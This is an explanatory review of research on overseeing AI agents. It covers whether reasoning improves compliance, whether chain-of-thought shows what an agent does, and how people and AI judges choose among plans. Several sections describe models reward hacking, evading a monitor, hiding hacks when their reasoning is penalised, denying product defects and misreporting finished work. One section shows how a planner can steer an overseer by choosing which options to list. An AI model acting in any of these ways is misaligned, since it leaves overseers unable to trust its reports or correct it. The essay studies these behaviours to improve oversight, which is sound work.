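After reasoning, three of the four models matched their stated values less well, and Gemini 3 Flash matched them slightly better. The changes are small but unlikely to be due to chance. A model that thinks carefully about someone's situation may have good reason to depart from its general statement of values, so a poorer match doesn't necessarily mean worse advice. But an overseer who relied on that statement would be wrong about the model's advice more often.

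GPT-4o's reasoning often included values such as power and achievement that were missing from its advice. Rakshit and colleagues had other models correct either the reasoning or the finished advice. Correcting the reasoning raised the score only from 0.432 to 0.444, while correcting the advice raised it from 0.451 to 0.577. Part of the larger gain is to be expected, because the system rewrote the advice with the same tool that produced the final score. But in blind comparisons, people also judged the rewritten advice a better match for the stated values about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties. For the cloud job, this suggests checking the settings the agent is about to apply, even if its reasoning covers all the right concerns.

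Reasoning had a better effect on honesty. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and telling the truth would cost that person a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models answered immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. Without reasoning, they favored honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning made Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models more likely to choose the honest option, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

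Yuan and colleagues think this happens partly because dishonest answers are less stable. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled another answer or added noise to the model's internal calculations, dishonest answers changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. Some of that difference would arise anyway, because most answers were honest and a random change would usually produce an honest one. The study measured what models recommended to other people, so it doesn't show that an agent would report its own mistakes more honestly after thinking longer.

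With current models, a small amount of extra reasoning may not change moral judgments much. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 scenarios. Turning reasoning on or raising it from a minimal level changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios. Some of these changes are probably noise, because repeated runs with the same settings gave different verdicts in up to 7% of scenarios. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

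### Reasoning about whose instruction takes priority

An agent may receive conflicting instructions. For example, the company's standing rules might forbid moving the archives, while a colleague asks the agent to move them. To follow the right instruction, the agent has to notice the conflict and work out who has authority.

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, when it conflicts with a user's message. For example, a system prompt might require at least eight highlighted sections, while the user asks for no special formatting. Half of the 7,192 training examples contained a conflict. A program checked whether each answer followed the system prompt, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answers that did.

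The table shows scores on a separate test of conflicting instructions. The "priority reminder" told the model to think about how the two instructions relate and to favor the system prompt if they conflict.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and priority reminder | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
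| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

Reasoning helped every model, and training helped most of them much more. The reminder also states the rule for settling conflicts, so some of its benefit may come from that information rather than from reasoning. Reasoning does seem to matter in training, because a version of Qwen3-8B trained and tested without it scored only 45.3%. But the content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. When Zheng and colleagues forced the trained model to keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, its score did not improve significantly.

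Reasoning also weakened a safeguard in the same models. With no safety rules in the system prompt, reasoning made all five more likely to comply with disguised harmful requests. The rate rose from 78% to 87% for Qwen3-8B and from 3% to 30% for Qwen3.6. However, Qwen3.6 without reasoning complied with only 61% of harmless requests, so its 3% rate was partly due to excessive refusal. Reasoning had the opposite effect on attacks that used text designed to override existing instructions. Their success rate fell from 74% to 56% on Qwen3-8B and from 34% to 13% on Qwen3.6. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model keep to a clear instruction when it has one, but can lead it to accept a clever pretext when it doesn't.

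### Choosing among several answers

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both longer reasoning and repeated sampling. They expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten by rewording it, adding a compatible request or changing a detail such as the word count. A model passed only if it obeyed the original rules in all ten versions. Of the 46 models, GPT-5 was the most reliable, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on the full groups.

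The researchers varied the amount of reasoning for four models. More reasoning usually helped, especially with GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. They then had models write several answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any answer followed the rules. Scores rose considerably as the number of answers increased, then leveled off at around 12. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did better with three answers per prompt than Llama 3.3 70B, the most reliable open model in the study, did with one.

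A simple calculation shows why sampling can help so much. If a model has a 90% chance of obeying each version of a prompt, independently of the others, its chance of obeying all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

With three answers per version, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%, and the chance of success on all ten versions is about 99%. Real gains are smaller and eventually stop, presumably because a model fails some prompts almost every time.

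This method assumes a selector that always recognizes an acceptable answer. A short program can do this for IFEval's rules, but Dong and colleagues warn that many other domains lack such a selector. The engineer could use a program to reject any plan that keeps backups for less than a month, but it would be harder to check automatically that people could still recover their files. If the selector is imperfect, generating more plans can eventually make the chosen one worse.

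### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in the tasks. Zheng and colleagues also ran their models on IFEval, where the instructions don't conflict. Reasoning lowered the three Qwen3 models' IFEval scores by 1 to 2 points but raised their scores on conflicting instructions by 10 to 14. Qwen3 models also became more honest after reasoning in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, but Qwen3-8B departed further from its stated values in Rakshit and colleagues' scenarios. Reasoning can therefore help or hurt the same family of models, depending on whether the task calls for precise wording, a choice between two instructions or a balance among ten values.

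Reasoning also seems to improve compliance most when training rewards compliance. Zheng and colleagues rewarded models for obeying the system prompt, and the models obeyed it more often. Models that Fu and colleagues rewarded for correct math answers became worse at following instructions about form.

Newer models may also use reasoning better. Qwen3.6, released in 2026, improved by 4 points on IFEval with reasoning, whereas the older Qwen3 models got slightly worse. But Qwen3.6 also has more parameters and a different design, so age may not be the reason. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) illustrates the problem with a claim its researchers withdrew, that training for reasoning makes models worse at emotional support. The reasoning models that did worse, o3 and DeepSeek R1, were compared with much newer chat models, while OpenAI's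 o1 did better than a chat model of its own time. Comparing one model with reasoning on and off avoids this problem, but few such comparisons test instruction following on models from 2026.

Only the sampling experiment by Dong and colleagues tests choosing among several independently written answers. The system that Rakshit and colleagues used to correct finished advice also compared complete answers, but these were successive rewrites of one response, and it kept a rewrite only if it scored at least as well as the best version so far. Yuan and colleagues, and Gema and colleagues in their shutdown questions, gave models options to choose between but varied only how long the models reasoned. The other studies lengthened the reasoning, turned it on or changed its subject, without requiring the model to consider alternatives. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning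 models tested hypotheses in 22% to 52% of their responses, compared with 4% to 18% for other models, so a long chain of reasoning does not guarantee that a model compared alternative plans.

These studies also tested written answers rather than agents carrying out tasks. The closest evidence on agents comes from Bhandari and colleagues' terminal tasks, where the larger proposer model ignored instructions less often when a second model chose among four possible actions. That experiment varied the number of possible actions, not how long the agent thought about each one.

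## Whether stated plans and reasoning show what an agent will do

Suppose the cloud agent sends the engineer three plans, recommends moving the archives because that carries the least risk, and gets her approval. Her review protects the company only if the list includes every plan the agent seriously considered, the explanation gives its actual reason for the recommendation, and the agent then does what she approved. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. The agent may have considered a fourth plan without writing it down. It may list every plan but leave out its real reason for preferring one. Or it may describe everything accurately, hit an error halfway through the move, and shorten the backups instead.

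Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect an agent's conduct from its written reasoning and actions. Even a partial account of what happened inside the model can reveal a bad plan, so the reasoning does not have to be complete. In *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from March 2025, GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, on coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than watching only actions and outputs.

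### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that most language models have to write down some of their reasoning on hard tasks because of how they are built. These models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only through the text, which the model processes again from the bottom layer up when it produces the next token. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough chain of steps has to pass through it. Because the models learned from human writing, people can usually read this text.

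On easier tasks, a model may think out loud from habit, but it doesn't have to. It could cut the backups to one day by changing a single setting, without writing anything about the choice. Falsifying the restore tests for weeks to hide the missing backups would probably take a lot of written reasoning. The argument is therefore more reassuring about elaborate schemes than about simple bad choices. Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Even if they do, the model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning.

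Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate models' written reasoning on legibility (whether the user could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer). Five models from 2025 averaged 97% to 99.9% for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage on difficult problems that they had solved correctly.

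These high scores are little evidence that models report the alternatives they consider. Reasoning that contains a full route to the answer gets full marks for coverage even if the model considered three other answers and mentioned none of them. Emmons and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't check whether the final output matches the reasoning, so a model could plan a safe response, produce a harmful one and still score well.

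Korbak and colleagues expect that several changes in how developers build models could make reasoning harder to read. Training that rewards only correct results does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning in plain English. A developer might also train the reasoning directly, to make it shorter or less offensive. Training the final answers can change the reasoning too, because the same network produces both.

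A new architecture could remove the need for written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which usually means running the same layers several times before writing each token. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say the model reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asks developers to publish measurements of monitorability.

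### Reasons that did not decide the outcome

Readable reasoning may still have little influence on the choice it appears to explain. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Monitorability Is Trainable* by having models continue from longer and longer portions of their own reasoning. They looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. At least one such passage appeared in 42% of one OpenAI open-weight model's traces on hard science questions, but in only 15% of a smaller model's traces on ethical judgments.

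The other traces may still have some value. Many small steps can add up, and reasoning that only confirms an early answer may still describe it correctly. But choosing among cloud plans partly requires judgment, and on such questions a model's answer may be largely fixed before it writes the reasons.

Sometimes the reasoning describes a different solution from the one the model produces. Anwar and colleagues examined a coding model trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. Its reasoning often described a general solution, but its program contained only the answers to those tests. The cheating agents in Hu and colleagues' study also left out or disguised many of their hacks.

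An agent can also mislead its overseer without writing a plan to do so. *why do models task game* examined agents, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro, that misrepresented their finished work. The reasoning before a false report was often just "Let me summarize what I've done." The study could not determine how much of this was deceptive intent and how much was a habit that results in deception. In either case, a monitor that looks for a plan to deceive would not find one in such reasoning.

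### Whether longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Anwar and colleagues found that shortening a model's reasoning makes the reasoning less informative. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. On hard science questions, its reasoning's combined score for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

They then tried to restore the lost information with a training method that rewards reasoning for predicting the model's output. The model attempts each prompt x several times, and each attempt produces reasoning z and an output o. The reward for an attempt is

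log P(o | x, z) − log (average of P(o | x, zₖ) over all n attempts),

divided by the length of the output. If the model's own reasoning gives its output a probability of 0.9 and the reasoning from the only other attempt gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the reward before division is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If both give it 0.5, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning wouldn't help anyone predict the output.

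The method focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how much the output that follows a given piece of reasoning may change, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. On the hard science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

The researchers also applied the method to two models with more serious problems. One was the coding model that had learned to evade a monitor. The other was a customer-service model that denied product defects. It had been trained on documents that encouraged concealment and described a monitor that would read its reasoning. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with a reward for length alone.

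| | Before | Rewarded for informative reasoning | Rewarded for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: hacks that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Coding: average length of reasoning | 53 tokens | 237 tokens | 233 tokens |
| Customer service: deceptive replies that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |
| Customer service: average length of reasoning | 124 tokens | 122 tokens | 374 tokens |

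Rewarding length alone barely helped with either model. On three sets of harmful requests, the new method made reasoning slightly shorter but more useful for predicting whether a response would be safe. On the model trained to be brief, however, rewarding length worked about as well as the new method, because that model had lost information by leaving out steps. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help an overseer when a model has been leaving out steps, but not when it has learned to conceal something.

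The training also improved the models' behavior. The coding model's hacking rate fell from 86% to 27%, and the customer-service model went from denying defects in 56% of relevant cases to 25%. But the monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the coding model's remaining hacks. Nobody yet knows how well these gains would hold up under further training or a determined attempt at evasion.

Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the agent can easily produce another plan. Missed hacks are a bigger problem. Suppose a tenth of an agent's plans are hacks, and the system replaces any plan that the monitor flags. If the monitor catches 37.4% of hacks and wrongly flags 3.9% of other plans, as it did with the coding model after training, the share of hacks among accepted plans falls only from 10% to 6.7%. If it caught 93.1% of hacks with the same rate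 of false alarms, the share would fall to 0.8%. Being able to replace rejected plans easily therefore doesn't make up for reasoning that conceals what is wrong with a plan.

### Penalizing the mention of a bad option

Penalizing a model for discussing a bad plan may teach it to carry out the plan without mentioning it. Suppose the cloud agent earns 10 points for skimping on backups and 7 for honest work, and the developer subtracts 5 points whenever its reasoning mentions skimping. Skimping openly now earns 5 points, so training moves the agent away from it. But skimping without mentioning it still earns 10, so the agent gains more from that than from honest work, as in Hochberg's model of training.

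The penalty also applies to an agent that brings up the one-day plan only to reject it. Such a remark is useful because the engineer learns from it that her instructions allow a plan she would hate. An agent that had learned to avoid the subject might list only plans that don't alarm her, and she couldn't tell whether it had never thought of the one-day plan or had learned not to mention it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so it does not show how Google trained Gemini 4 Argon. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of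 hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the number of hacks rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. As a rough estimate from these figures, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones fell from about 89 to 80. An overseer who counted hacking-related words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though hacking had increased and silent hacking had roughly quadrupled.

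In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which can also happen without a penalty as a model learns to exploit its rewards. Dragan and Popa cite the penalized run to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

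Some direct training of reasoning may be justified. In *CoT Monitoring*, a small amount of training against a monitor produced more capable and better-behaved agents. Korbak and colleagues accept that a large improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. But a developer can't judge that trade-off from the reasoning alone, because a model that has stopped cheating may write the same reasoning as one that still cheats but no longer mentions it. The developer also needs to check what the model did, for example with hidden tests.

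Models can also withhold information without such training. According to Anwar and colleagues, Google found that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to. Its written reasoning is therefore useful evidence under ordinary conditions, but weaker if the model has a reason to hide something.

### Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

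Even a complete and honest plan shows what an agent will do only if the agent follows it. Oota and colleagues found that agents often departed from their declared plans, and that the problem grew quickly with the number of steps. On simulated household tasks, the three models followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. They almost never followed longer ones.

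Longer plans give a model more chances to deviate, which could explain the decline for DeepSeek-V4. It kept to 37% of the shorter plans. If its chance of completing each step in order were the same whatever the plan's length, it would keep to about 23% of the plans with six or seven steps, and it kept to 21%. The same calculation predicts 36% for Gemma 4, but it kept to only 5%, so something besides the extra chances to deviate made longer plans harder for it to follow.

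The percentages depend on a rough measurement. Two people checked 100 of the runs, and the automatic checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was low in both cases, between 0.31 and 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An agent can have a good reason to depart from its plan, such as finding that someone has already moved a file. It can also do harm and still count as faithful to the plan, because the checker allows extra actions between the planned steps. For example, it could move the archives as planned but also delete the backups. The engineer needs a check for actions that the plan doesn't mention as well as for skipped steps.

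Forcing an agent to follow its plan helps less with approval than the best results suggest. DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48% to 92% with an executor that ran several candidate plans separately and then had a judge choose the best result. On the cloud job, that executor would have tried all three plans before anyone chose between them. The executor closest to what the engineer needs writes a complete plan in advance and follows it without changes. It succeeded on only 56% of the household tasks, compared with 48% for an agent that was free to depart from its plan.

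In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested whether a plan controls an agent's next choice. They used customer-service and office tasks in which an agent could usefully start by looking up either of two pieces of information, A or B. They wrote pairs of plans that differed only in whether A or B took priority, and also ran the agent with no plan. The main experiment covered 160 tasks and two OpenAI models.

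On the retail tasks, one model looked up A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% when the plan put B first. A researcher who tested the plan's influence only by removing the A-first plan would see a change of 6 points and might conclude that the agent hardly used it. Switching the priority changed the choice by almost 91 points. The two measurements are related by

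P(A | plan A) − P(A | plan B) = [P(A | plan A) − P(A | no plan)] + [P(A | no plan) − P(A | plan B)],

which for this model gives 90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6. The first difference is small because the agent would usually have chosen A anyway. Li and colleagues call the mistake of reading it as weak control the "default trap". Across both models and all three kinds of task, switching priorities changed the choice by 67 to 99 points, while removing the A-first plan changed it by only 6 to 24.

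Without a plan, the agents' choices depended heavily on presentation. In a further experiment with three models, reversing the order of a customer's records changed how often the agent chose A by 63 to 98 percentage points. With a plan, switching the priority changed this rate by 97 to 100 percentage points, whichever order the records were in. This gives overseers a strong reason to state a preference, because an agent without one may start with whatever is listed first.

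Plans that controlled an agent's first choice did not reliably improve the final result. In 1,080 full-task runs, having a plan changed the success rate by between −19 and +8 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. On the retail and airline tasks, all of the differences could have been due to chance. A single sentence stating the priority also controlled the first choice almost completely on those tasks, so the rest of the plan may have added little.

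The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues supplied the plans, kept them in view and mostly measured one harmless choice, whereas Oota and colleagues followed agents through many steps of plans the agents had written themselves. An agent can obey a clear instruction about what to do next and still lose track of a long plan. The company might therefore get better results by giving its agent one approved step at a time and blocking any change the plan doesn't list. If a step failed, the agent would have to ask the engineer for a new plan, which would slow the work but leave the choice to her.

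## Whether people and AI judges choose better when shown alternatives

Leaving the choice to the engineer protects the company only if she chooses well. Seeing the one-day backup plan next to two others might make her wonder why it saves more, or she might pick it because it saves the most. The experiment closest to her situation asked people to interpret statistics, and none of the options was harmful.

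### One analysis or several

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a class trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. The teacher checks it against the aquarium's website, sees no mistake, and has to pay a surcharge on arrival. Checking the agent's steps could not reveal the problem, because each step was a reasonable reading of the request and the teacher needed to know that there was another.

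To test whether showing people such alternatives helps, the researchers recruited 48 people who knew some statistics. Each person considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and what decides fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. For each question, experts had specified nine defensible analyses of the same data, and an AI agent had run them. The results ranged from a negative effect to a positive one. On one question, participants saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. On the other, half saw all nine analyses and half saw only the three with the lowest, median and highest results.

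Participants marked their best guess on a scale before and after seeing the results. The researchers then calculated how much weight each person had given to the extreme result:

(final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief).

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 4 and ends at 3 has given the result a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and 1 means adopting it completely.

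When participants saw alternatives, this weight was 0.28 lower on average, a standardized effect of −0.63. That is very large for a psychology experiment and unlikely to be due to chance. These participants' final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine results. They spent about 138 seconds longer on the task and found it more mentally demanding. But they became hardly any less certain, even though the direction of the effect differed between analyses.

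Showing people nine analyses instead of three added little. The weight they gave the extreme result fell slightly further, but with only 24 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. People who saw nine also reported slightly less of the mental effort that goes into learning.

The design made alternatives look as useful as possible, because the single analysis was always the most extreme of the nine. If an agent had reported the median analysis, there would have been much less to correct.

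Participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or statistical model to change, and ten others mentioned changing one in general terms. An overseer who sees a single plan may likewise not think to ask about alternatives.

It is less clear that the main result carries over to plans. Five participants said they settled on the median analysis, which is a sensible way to handle conflicting estimates, but the engineer can't take the median of three cloud plans and has to find out what is wrong with one of them. Four participants looked for the single correct analysis, and one chose the analysis that best matched what they already believed. The study can't show whether these people chose well, because it had no right answer to compare their choices with.

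### Approving a single plan

Most studies of people supervising agents show each person one plan at a time. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, and others could do both or neither.

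Three of the six plans had flaws. In one task, the user wanted two currency trades, but the plan put both into a single step, and the agent could take only one action per step. The unedited plan never worked. Even so, 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it said they trusted it. Among those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% got the right result.

Being able to edit plans did not make people better at telling good plans from bad ones. Their edits slightly lowered the average quality of four plans, including the three that had been perfect. Checking each action helped more on one task. The agent had a good plan for a trip to Japan but usually picked an itinerary that didn't match it, and its success rate rose from 3–6% to about 22% when people could correct its actions.

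People judged the plans somewhat better than these figures suggest. He and colleagues counted any trust in a flawed plan as a mistake, but one of the flawed plans led to the right result in at least two-thirds of cases. People also had to remember a rule of the software from a short tutorial to notice the problem with the currency plan. Still, most people trusted a plan that could not succeed, and giving them the tools to fix it changed little.

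People may like having control over a plan without using it. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, asked 24 people to make spreadsheets with two versions of an agent, one that started work immediately and one that asked questions and then presented a plan. Fourteen people praised being able to edit the plan, but only ten changed it, even counting those who asked the agent to do it, and only two edited it directly. The two versions produced similar spreadsheets.

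Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and those answers supplied 37% of their new requirements, while reading the plan prompted only 7%. The engineer might therefore say more about backups if the agent asked how far back she needs to recover files than if it showed her a plan and waited for corrections.

### Plans that list what the agent rejected

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tested a format that comes closer to showing alternatives. For each important decision, the plan lists the options the agent rejected and why. The plan also lists the agent's assumptions, the evidence for them and the checks that the finished work must pass. Sixteen developers planned one software feature with this system and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex.

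Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions. The developers made 83 separate requests or comments with Waypoint and 54 without it. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6 without it, and corrected or added required behavior 15 times, compared with 7.

They also felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent proceed without further changes, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38. Fifteen of the 16 thought Waypoint had helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly. A format that makes people more willing to approve a plan without helping them understand it would be dangerous, though such a short quiz with 16 people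 could easily miss a real improvement.

The commitments that developers added to the plans affected the agents' work. When Felder and colleagues had agents carry out the plans, the agents fulfilled 31 of the 33 commitments added with Waypoint and 11 of the 18 added without it. But nobody had to reject a seriously bad plan, because all 32 plans produced software that passed the researchers' tests, as did 16 attempts with no plan. Waypoint also changed several things at once, so the effect of listing rejected options is unknown.

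Before building the system, the researchers interviewed ten people who work with coding agents. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little review. Five had approved plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes later. One said constant requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter. These habits do little harm when every change can be undone, but the engineer cannot restore backups the agent has deleted.

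### Interrupting only for real choices

An agent could avoid training people to press Enter by asking only when there is something to decide. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built such an agent for blind and low-vision people, who often can't see what a web agent is choosing between. They had first given four people an ordinary web agent for a week. When one of them asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several flavors at the same price and didn't mention the others. Interviews showed that participants hadn't known about the other options in 95% of such cases.

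Before each action, Morae generates and answers questions about whether the request is incomplete or several options fit it. If there is a real choice, it gathers enough detail to explain the differences, pauses and lets the user decide.

Ten other people tried Morae, the ordinary agent and OpenAI's Operator. With Morae, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, versus 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the ordinary agent. Morae took an average of 129 seconds, Operator 87 and the ordinary agent 56. Morae also had sound cues and controls designed for screen readers, so the pauses may not explain the whole improvement.

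In a separate test on 256 tasks, Morae raised about 70% of the choices it should have raised with the user, and about 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. An agent that treats how long to keep backups as a technical detail would not ask the engineer about it, however carefully she answers the questions she does get.

### AI systems as judges

The company could also ask another AI model to choose among the plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make a much harder judgment, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard because the quality of a research proposal is very hard to verify otherwise. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher.

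The pairs were probably clearer than most real choices. According to the post announcing *TASTE*, researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark uses only their strong preferences. One commenter estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that the models had used little reasoning and no web search, so both people and models might have done better with more resources.

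With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, while the experts' 77% is well outside that range. So models that can write a good research plan may still be poor at choosing between two plans.

Cloud plans should be easier to judge, because a model can work out that backups kept for only one day won't help someone who discovers a damaged file more than a day after it was damaged. TASTE also doesn't test whether alternatives help a judge, because the models always saw two proposals together.

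### How presentation affects the choice

Seeing several options can also expose a judge to irrelevant cues. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game for which they already had results from people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The contents start out hidden, and the player loses points for each look at part of a basket. The researchers varied how the game presented the baskets.

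When the game offered one basket as the default, people chose it 88% of the time, up from 51%. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it almost every time. Both people and models scored higher with the default than without it, because it was usually a good basket.

In another version, the game suggested a basket at the start and revealed part of its contents for free. It picked the basket at random, so the suggestion was not a sign of quality. People took 37% of these suggestions, while the models took between 62% and 99%. With suggestions, people averaged 172 points and no model averaged more than 159, although GPT-4o had scored 171 without them, about as well as people. When the suggestion came after a model had chosen a basket, the model sometimes switched to a worse one. Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

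These models are old, and newer ones may be less suggestible. But Li and colleagues saw something similar in customer-service agents, whose choices depended heavily on the order of the records unless a priority was stated. A developer can reduce the risk by removing recommendations from the list, showing the list to the judge several times in different orders, and sending the decision to a person if the judge's choice changes.

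### The influence of whoever writes the list

Shuffling a list does not restore the plans that were left off it. Suppose a planner has ten plans and shows the engineer three, and she always picks the one she likes best. The planner can get her to accept any plan except her two least favorite by listing it with two she likes less. She may therefore end up with her eighth choice out of ten, even though she compared the three options perfectly.

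In general, a planner that shows k of m plans can bring about any of her top

m − k + 1

choices. If it instead picked the k plans at random, the best one on the list would have an average rank of

(m + 1)/(k + 1),

where 1 is her favorite. With three plans out of ten, that is 2.75. Longer lists leave the planner less room. If it has to show eight of the ten, it can't push her below her third choice, though she then has eight plans to read.

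A planner can narrow the engineer's choice this way by accident. If it lists the three plans with the largest savings, they may be one-day backups, two-day backups and leaving out the largest database, none of which is a good option. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, experts wrote the analyses and the researchers chose a balanced set of three. Nobody has tested this, but if an agent had chosen the three highest results, participants would have seen apparent agreement and might have been misled more than by a single result.

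The overseer is also unlikely to notice missing alternatives. Few participants in that study could name another analysis, and the people who used an ordinary web agent before Peng and colleagues built Morae seldom knew it had skipped other options.

One protection is to let the engineer reject the whole list. If she refuses every plan below some standard, and can tell which plans meet it, the planner can only bring about plans that do. She could also ask a different planner that hasn't seen the list for its own suggestions, which is another reason for the varied planners in Drexler's open agency. The company could also record every candidate and show her a few of the discarded ones at random. Over many jobs, this might reveal that a planner keeps leaving a certain kind of plan off the list, but it wouldn't reveal plans the planner never wrote down.

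### Testing whether alternatives help people reject bad plans

An experiment on the engineer's problem would have to include plans that follow an instruction but defeat its purpose. One group would see such a plan alone, a second would see it with two sound plans, and a third would see it with two other flawed ones. The main measure would be how often each group rejected the flawed plan they all saw.

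Rejecting a plan is different from not choosing it. If one of three plans is flawed, a person who picks at random will avoid it two-thirds of the time without noticing the flaw. The researchers should therefore ask participants to accept or reject each plan before choosing one. They should also count how often participants reject sound plans, because someone who rejects every plan would otherwise get a perfect score.

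In nearly all of these studies, people took longer when they had more to consider, so the extra time, rather than the alternatives, could explain any improvement in their choices. A fair comparison would include a group that has to study a single plan for just as long, and perhaps another that sees a single plan with a written critique. If the critique worked as well as two more plans, an overseer could get the same protection with less reading.

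The groups would need to be much larger than in most of these studies. If 20% of people reject a flawed plan when they see it alone and 35% reject it when they also see alternatives, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers should also vary who writes the list of alternatives. In one version, a neutral planner would pick them, and in another, a planner would pick them to get the flawed plan accepted. AI judges could take the same test, with the plans shown in several orders. If people rejected flawed plans more often with the neutral planner's list but less often with the other planner's, a company would need an independent source of alternatives before it could rely on its engineer's choice.
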